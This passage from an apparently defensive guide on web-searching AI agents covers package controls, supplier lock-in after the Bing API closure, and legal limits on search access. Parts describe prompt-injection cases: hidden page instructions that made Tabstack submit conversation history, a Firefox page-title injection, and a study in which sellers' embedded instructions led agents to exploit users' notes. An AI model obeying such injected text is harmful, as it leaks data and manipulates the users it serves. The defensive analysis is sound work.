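| Control | Invented name that an attacker registered | Unauthorised Cline release | Old version with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of packages | Blocks it | Allows it if Cline is on the list | Allows it unless the list covers versions |
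| Fixed versions with checksums | No help at first installation | Blocks it for existing users | Keeps it in place |
| Waiting period of a few days | Blocks it while it is new | Blocks it | Delays the repair |
| Isolated installation without secrets | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Little effect once the program is in use |
| Human review | Works if the reviewer checks the name | Probably misses it | Works if the reviewer checks for flaws |

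An **approved list** limits the agent to installing packages that someone has already accepted. This needn't cause many delays. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents added a new package. The list should also cover the packages that an approved package depends on, or a hostile one can still be installed.

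Some companies instead use a guard that blocks packages known to contain malware. This is more convenient, but it lets through malware that nobody has flagged yet. *YUL* describes a stricter check by Bagmar and Saraf (2026), which refuses misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted and known-vulnerable packages. The check caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios, but it examines only installation commands, and agents often add packages by editing the manifest directly.

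**Fixed versions with checksums.** A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The developer records the exact version and checksum of every package, and the package manager rejects any file that doesn't match. This ensures that everyone installs the same code, but not that the code is safe. Agents don't always specify an exact version, and a general label such as "v4" can later point to different code. Both agents in the *YUL* tests used such labels in all 30 runs when writing GitHub Actions workflows, which automate tasks such as testing and publishing.

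With a waiting period, the package manager ignores any version published in, say, the last week. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the unauthorised Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared, and Cline replaced it within eight hours, so a one-day wait would have been enough. Waiting only helps if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. It delays security fixes too, but a developer can make an exception for an urgent fix after a person has checked it.

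The waiting period conflicts with the advice to use the latest version. *YUL* presents a program that blocks an agent from adding any version except the latest. With it, Opus ended on the latest version in 39 of 42 runs where it had first chosen an outdated one, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. But on the morning of 17 February, this program would have rejected the safe version of Cline and recommended the unauthorised one. A better rule would require the newest version that has passed the waiting period and has no known flaws.

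Teaching models to distrust injected text can also make them distrust legitimate messages. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that the same program's corrections were a prompt injection, because they named versions newer than its training data and arrived as unexplained error messages. It usually accepted them in the end, often after checking. Opus did not suspect them, because Claude Code labels these messages and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. Developers should make sure that an agent can tell where their safety messages come from.

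The agent installs and tests packages in a temporary environment without passwords or keys. Saram Consulting's *Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) also recommends blocking all network access except to package registries. With these measures, a malicious package can steal little during installation. But a package that does no harm in the test can still do harm later, when it runs elsewhere as part of the finished program, perhaps with customers' data.

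A person should decide whether to approve requests that the other controls neither allow nor block. The reviewer should see the package's exact name, publisher and age, and where the agent found it. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs advises users to watch for a project whose releases suddenly lack attestations, which are signed records of how a release was built. Limiting review to unusual requests helps avoid approval fatigue.

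For the program that tracks room prices, the agent might need two packages from the approved list and a third package, published nine days earlier by an unknown account, that it found in a forum answer. The agent can install the first two without any questions. For the third, the reviewer might ask the agent to find an established package or write the few lines of code itself.

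## Limiting dependence on search and model suppliers

Search services and hosted models run on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change or close them. By contrast, a company can keep using a downloaded package even if its developer disappears.

### What the agent needs each time it runs

A web-searching agent depends on five things at run time:

| | If it changes | If it stops working | If its owner withdraws it |
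|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Other pages come first, perhaps including hostile ones | The model may answer from memory | The company needs a new supplier, with new prices and terms |
| Page-fetching service | Text arrives in another form, which can weaken a detector | The agent has only extracts from search results | The company has to switch or run its own |
| Model | It may obey instructions that the old version ignored | The agent stops, or a fallback model takes over | The company has to repeat its security tests |
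| Safeguards | They may miss more attacks or block more harmless pages | The agent may carry on unprotected | The company has to limit the agent's actions more strictly |
| Web pages | The same question gets a different answer | The agent turns to weaker sources | The evidence for an earlier answer is gone |

Failures that nobody notices can do the most harm. If the search service is down and the model answers from its training, it may confidently recommend a hotel that has closed. The program around the model should tell the user when the model answered without searching. If a detector stops responding, the program can let the agent keep reading but block payments and messages until the detector is back.

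### Thirteen weeks to replace Bing

For years, the Bing Search APIs let other companies' programs query Microsoft's search engine. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft gave customers 91 days' notice that it would close the APIs on 11 August. PPC Land (2025) reported that the closure applied to both free and paying customers, and that Microsoft stopped new deployments immediately. Some large customers may have had better terms. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentioned reports that the closure wouldn't affect DuckDuckGo, a search engine that uses Bing's results.

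Microsoft directed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, which worked only inside its cloud platform, Azure. Developers received an answer written by a model, with links to its sources, but not the search results themselves. ITC.ua (2025) argued that this was no real alternative, because nobody could build a full search function on it. Without the page text, developers also couldn't defend against prompt injection by running a detector on the text, passing it to a quarantined model or keeping a copy of what the model read.

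The replacement had weaker privacy terms than customers might have expected from Azure. Microsoft warns in its documentation that queries sent to the service leave Azure's compliance boundary and that its usual data protection addendum doesn't apply to them.

It also cost more at first, though prices later fell. The last column of this table shows the yearly bill for an agent that makes 10,000 searches a day:

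| Service | Price per 1,000 searches | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Search APIs, three paid tiers, 2025 | $6 to $25 | $21,900 to $91,250 |
| Grounding with Bing Search, 2025 | $35 | $127,750 |
| Grounding with Bing Search, by June 2026 | $14 | $51,100 |
| Web IQ, October 2026 | $7 | $25,550 |

The services aren't equivalent. PPC Land points out, for example, that customers of the 2025 replacement also had to pay for Azure's agent service.

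Web IQ, which Microsoft launched in June 2026, is closer to the original product. Baeke (2026), in *Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ*, describes using the old APIs and finding their first replacements too closely tied to Azure's own agents. Web IQ works with any program and any model but still requires a paid Azure subscription. Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026) announced on 17 November that Web IQ was open to all Azure customers. A company that rebuilt its agent around one of the first replacements in the summer of 2025 might have wanted to rebuild it again within a year.

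Customers who wanted ordinary search results could turn to Brave, which sells access to its own index. Cohere, Perplexity and Mistral were already using it, according to ITC.ua. PPC Land (2026) reports that Brave launched a service for AI systems six days before the Bing closure. Others stayed with Microsoft, including Yahoo, which built its AI search product Scout on Bing's grounding service. These reports don't give the number of customers who chose each option.

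### Many search services, few indexes

Few companies maintain a web index because it requires software that repeatedly visits billions of pages. Google and Microsoft have the largest in the West, and Brave has a smaller independent one. Many other companies sell search to agents but have no index of their own. According to Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, one such company, Tavily, has to reroute its searches when a large supplier withdraws.

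Owners of a search index can also restrict how customers use it. In March 2023, Microsoft threatened to cut off rival search engines that used Bing's data for their own AI chat products, according to people quoted in TechCentral's *Microsoft threatens to restrict data from rival AI search tools* (2023).

A second search supplier is therefore much less useful if it relies on the same index as the first. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

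0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 13 minutes a year

If both suppliers depend on one index and that index causes all the failures, the figure is still 44 hours. The overlap isn't always obvious. Baeke reports Microsoft's statement that the platform behind Web IQ also powers ChatGPT, so a company that uses ChatGPT's search and keeps Web IQ in reserve may have less protection than it expects. A buyer should ask each supplier whose index it uses.

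### Access that depends on courts and publishers

Several legal disputes could change who may supply web search to agents. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a US judge ordered it in September 2025 to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors, and to sell them search results for a limited time. Google appealed in January 2026. A company that only wants search for its own agent probably wouldn't qualify, but it could benefit if the order leads more companies to sell search results.

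SerpApi gets Google's results without Google's permission by sending automated searches that look like those of ordinary users. Its customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google sued under a US law against bypassing technical protection for copyrighted works. In July 2026, the judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* explains that Google hadn't plausibly shown that its anti-scraping system acted with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appeared in the results.

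Google then added its content licensing terms to the complaint (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). The judge dismissed the rest of the case on 9 November but gave Google 21 days to amend it again (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). These rulings favour SerpApi, but they don't oblige Google to give it access. Google can still improve its technical barriers, so SerpApi's customers need a backup whatever the courts decide.

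Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet agent shopped through users' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same rights as the user who sends it. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court temporarily paused it. Until the courts settle the question, a company can't assume that a customer's consent is enough if the website objects.

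Publishers can also keep agents out without going to court. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network serves a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Microsoft says that Web IQ respects publishers' access rules, so a page that a person can read may be missing from the agent's results. Businesses that want agents to recommend them have little reason to block crawlers. As more news sites and other independent sources block them, promotional pages could make up a larger share of what agents can read.

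### How security makes it harder to leave

A supplier's resistance to prompt injection can be a good reason to choose it, but it also makes switching to another supplier harder. The customer has tested only one model, with one set of safeguards, in its own software. Another model may follow different injected instructions, and a customer that switches usually loses the first supplier's detectors and action checks.

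Switching models requires new tests, and the number of tests rises with the kinds of harm a company has to rule out. If it makes 300 attempts at each of five kinds of harm, it needs 1,500 runs for every candidate model. It also has to check that the new model still does its ordinary work. The company may decide that a cheaper or better model isn't worth this effort, and so become locked in to its current supplier. Even if it stays, it may have to test again, because the supplier can update or retire the model it tested.

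Protections in the company's own software are easier to keep when the company changes models. A spending limit on the payment card works with any model, and so does a rule that the agent may email only the address in the booking record. A company that relies more on such limits has less to prove about each new model.

A company that moves to a model on its own machines depends less on a supplier but may face a greater risk from injection. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* notes that local models are usually less powerful and may be worse at distinguishing malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

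### One repair for every customer

Staying with a large supplier also has a security advantage, because the supplier can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Brave found such a flaw in Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses and acts on websites for other companies' agents. When Brave's researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page containing hidden instructions, it instead went to another site, entered the conversation history in a form and submitted it.

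Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026. Mozilla confirmed it the next day and deployed a fix on 1 June, which Brave verified. Tabstack itself runs the model and the browser, so customers didn't have to install anything.

Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* explains that the main repair was in the shared browser engine, outside the model. New software checks where a value came from, what kind of field it would go into and whether a person approved it. The agent can still fill in search boxes and date pickers by itself, but not free-text or sensitive fields. The software also restricts where the agent can submit forms. This protection should still work if the model changes, because the model doesn't make these decisions.

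Mozilla also put tags around web text and called this boundary structural. The tags are structural, but their protection depends on the model learning to follow them, so the form checks deserve more confidence than the tags.

When a supplier fixes a flaw for all its customers at once, the fix can interrupt legitimate work. A customer whose agent sends enquiries through hotels' contact forms would have had to tell Tabstack which sites to trust. Because customers shared the same engine, the flaw also potentially exposed all of them until 1 June. A company with its own browsing software might have avoided that flaw, but it would have had to find and fix its own software's flaws.

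A large supplier does not always fix the underlying problem. CyberInsider describes a flaw in Firefox's chatbot feature that let instructions in a web page's title enter a prompt sent on the user's behalf. The security company ERNW disclosed it to Mozilla in October 2025, and discussions continued until April 2026. Mozilla's fix limits the length of the title. According to Insinuator, this makes an attack unlikely to succeed but still puts a stranger's text in the user's prompt. A buyer should look at how a supplier fixed past flaws as well as how quickly.

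### Sellers that steer the agent

The businesses whose products an agent recommends are also suppliers with their own interests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested what happens when a seller adds instructions to the text about its own product. The seller couldn't see the user's private information or change the facts about any product. But the agent could read the user's notes and preferences, and the seller instructed it to use them to promote the product.

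GPT-5 acted as the assistant in three test environments, and six models played the users. Each user could choose among three options or reject them all. The table shows how often users accepted the seller's product, averaged across the six models:

| Test environment | Ordinary product text | With the seller's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

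Connecting the product to the user's needs made the most difference. In PARE, with GPT-5 also simulating the user, instructions that only promoted the product raised acceptance from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding instructions to make that connection raised it to 79.9%. The seller never learned anything about the user, so a defence against data leaks would have detected nothing.

Real people might be harder or easier to persuade than these simulated users. The products always met the users' basic requirements, and in a follow-up test the users rejected every proposal with the wrong configuration. The study therefore shows that a seller might persuade users to choose its product over other plausible options, but not that it could sell them a plainly unsuitable one.

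A second search supplier offers little protection against prompt injection, because both suppliers would probably return the same seller's text. The map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call reads each product page, is a better defence as long as those calls can't see the user's notes.

Wang and colleagues didn't test search or model suppliers that favour particular sellers. Such a supplier could influence the agent more than a seller can, since it chooses which products the agent sees. A company could check for such favouritism by comparing two suppliers' rankings for the same requests.

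### A plan for switching

A company can start by estimating how long it would need to replace a supplier. Suppose it takes three weeks to choose a new one, four to agree a contract, three to change the software and four to test it. The total is 14 weeks, one week more than the notice Microsoft gave its Bing customers. If the company did most of this work in advance, it might need only a week or two.

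The first step is to put a neutral interface between the agent and its search supplier. The agent uses two functions that belong to the company:

```
search(query, language, limit) -> address, title, date, text
fetch(address)                 -> final_address, time, text
```

A small adapter translates these calls for each supplier, so changing suppliers requires a new adapter rather than a new agent. The adapters should all return text in the same format, because a detector that works well on HTML may do worse on short passages. Ready-made gateways can save some of this work, but they don't make all services equivalent. For example, LiteLLM's *Grounding with Bing Search (Microsoft Foundry)* describes an adapter that returns results from a search run by a model. If the company needs to inspect the original text, that adapter can't replace one that returns it.

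The company should also save a copy of any page behind an important decision. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. Pages can also change while keeping the same address. If a hotel changes its cancellation terms after the traveller books, a dated copy can show which terms the agent relied on. The agent still has to check the live page before the next booking, because the saved terms may be out of date. A saved page can contain an injected instruction, so the agent should treat it as untrusted every time it reads it.

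A search supplier's contract may forbid storing its results, so it is safer to fetch the page directly from the hotel's website and save that copy, if the site's terms and copyright law allow it.

The third step is to keep a second supplier ready and use it regularly. An agent that makes 10,000 searches a day could send 500 of them to the second supplier. At $7 per 1,000 searches, that costs about $1,280 a year, though staff time will probably cost more. The company running the agent can compare how often each supplier finds the right page and how many pages trigger the detector. However, the second supplier also sees some of the users' queries.

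A backup model must go through the full injection tests before it can take over all the agent's work. If the main model stops working before those tests are complete, the backup can answer questions from public pages, but the program should stop it from making payments, sending messages or reading private data.

Finally, the company should read the contract before it builds anything. Microsoft's terms for Web IQ show how much they can affect the rest of the plan:

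| Subject | Web IQ's terms | What the company may need |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | No storing or caching of content, with limited exceptions | Permission to keep a record of what the agent read |
| Testing | No use of content to evaluate models or services | Written permission for security tests and comparisons |
| Suspension | Possible without notice if the customer breaks the rules on use with language models | Time to correct a mistake |
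| Reporting | The customer reports which results it cites and which ones users act on, within 15 minutes | A waiver, or users' informed consent |
| News publishers | The customer pays any fees that publishers are owed | An estimate of the possible cost |

The testing clause could prevent a customer from running comparisons that would help it switch suppliers. The company should also ask for a notice period for any closure that is longer than the time it needs to switch, and for notice before a supplier changes a model or safeguard that the company has tested.

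A small company may have to accept standard terms, but it can still choose a supplier whose terms allow storage and testing, and avoid a long commitment unless the discount is large. Microsoft's price for agent web search fell from $35 to $7 per 1,000 searches between August 2025 and October 2026, so a customer who had locked in the earlier price for two years would have ended up paying five times the new rate.
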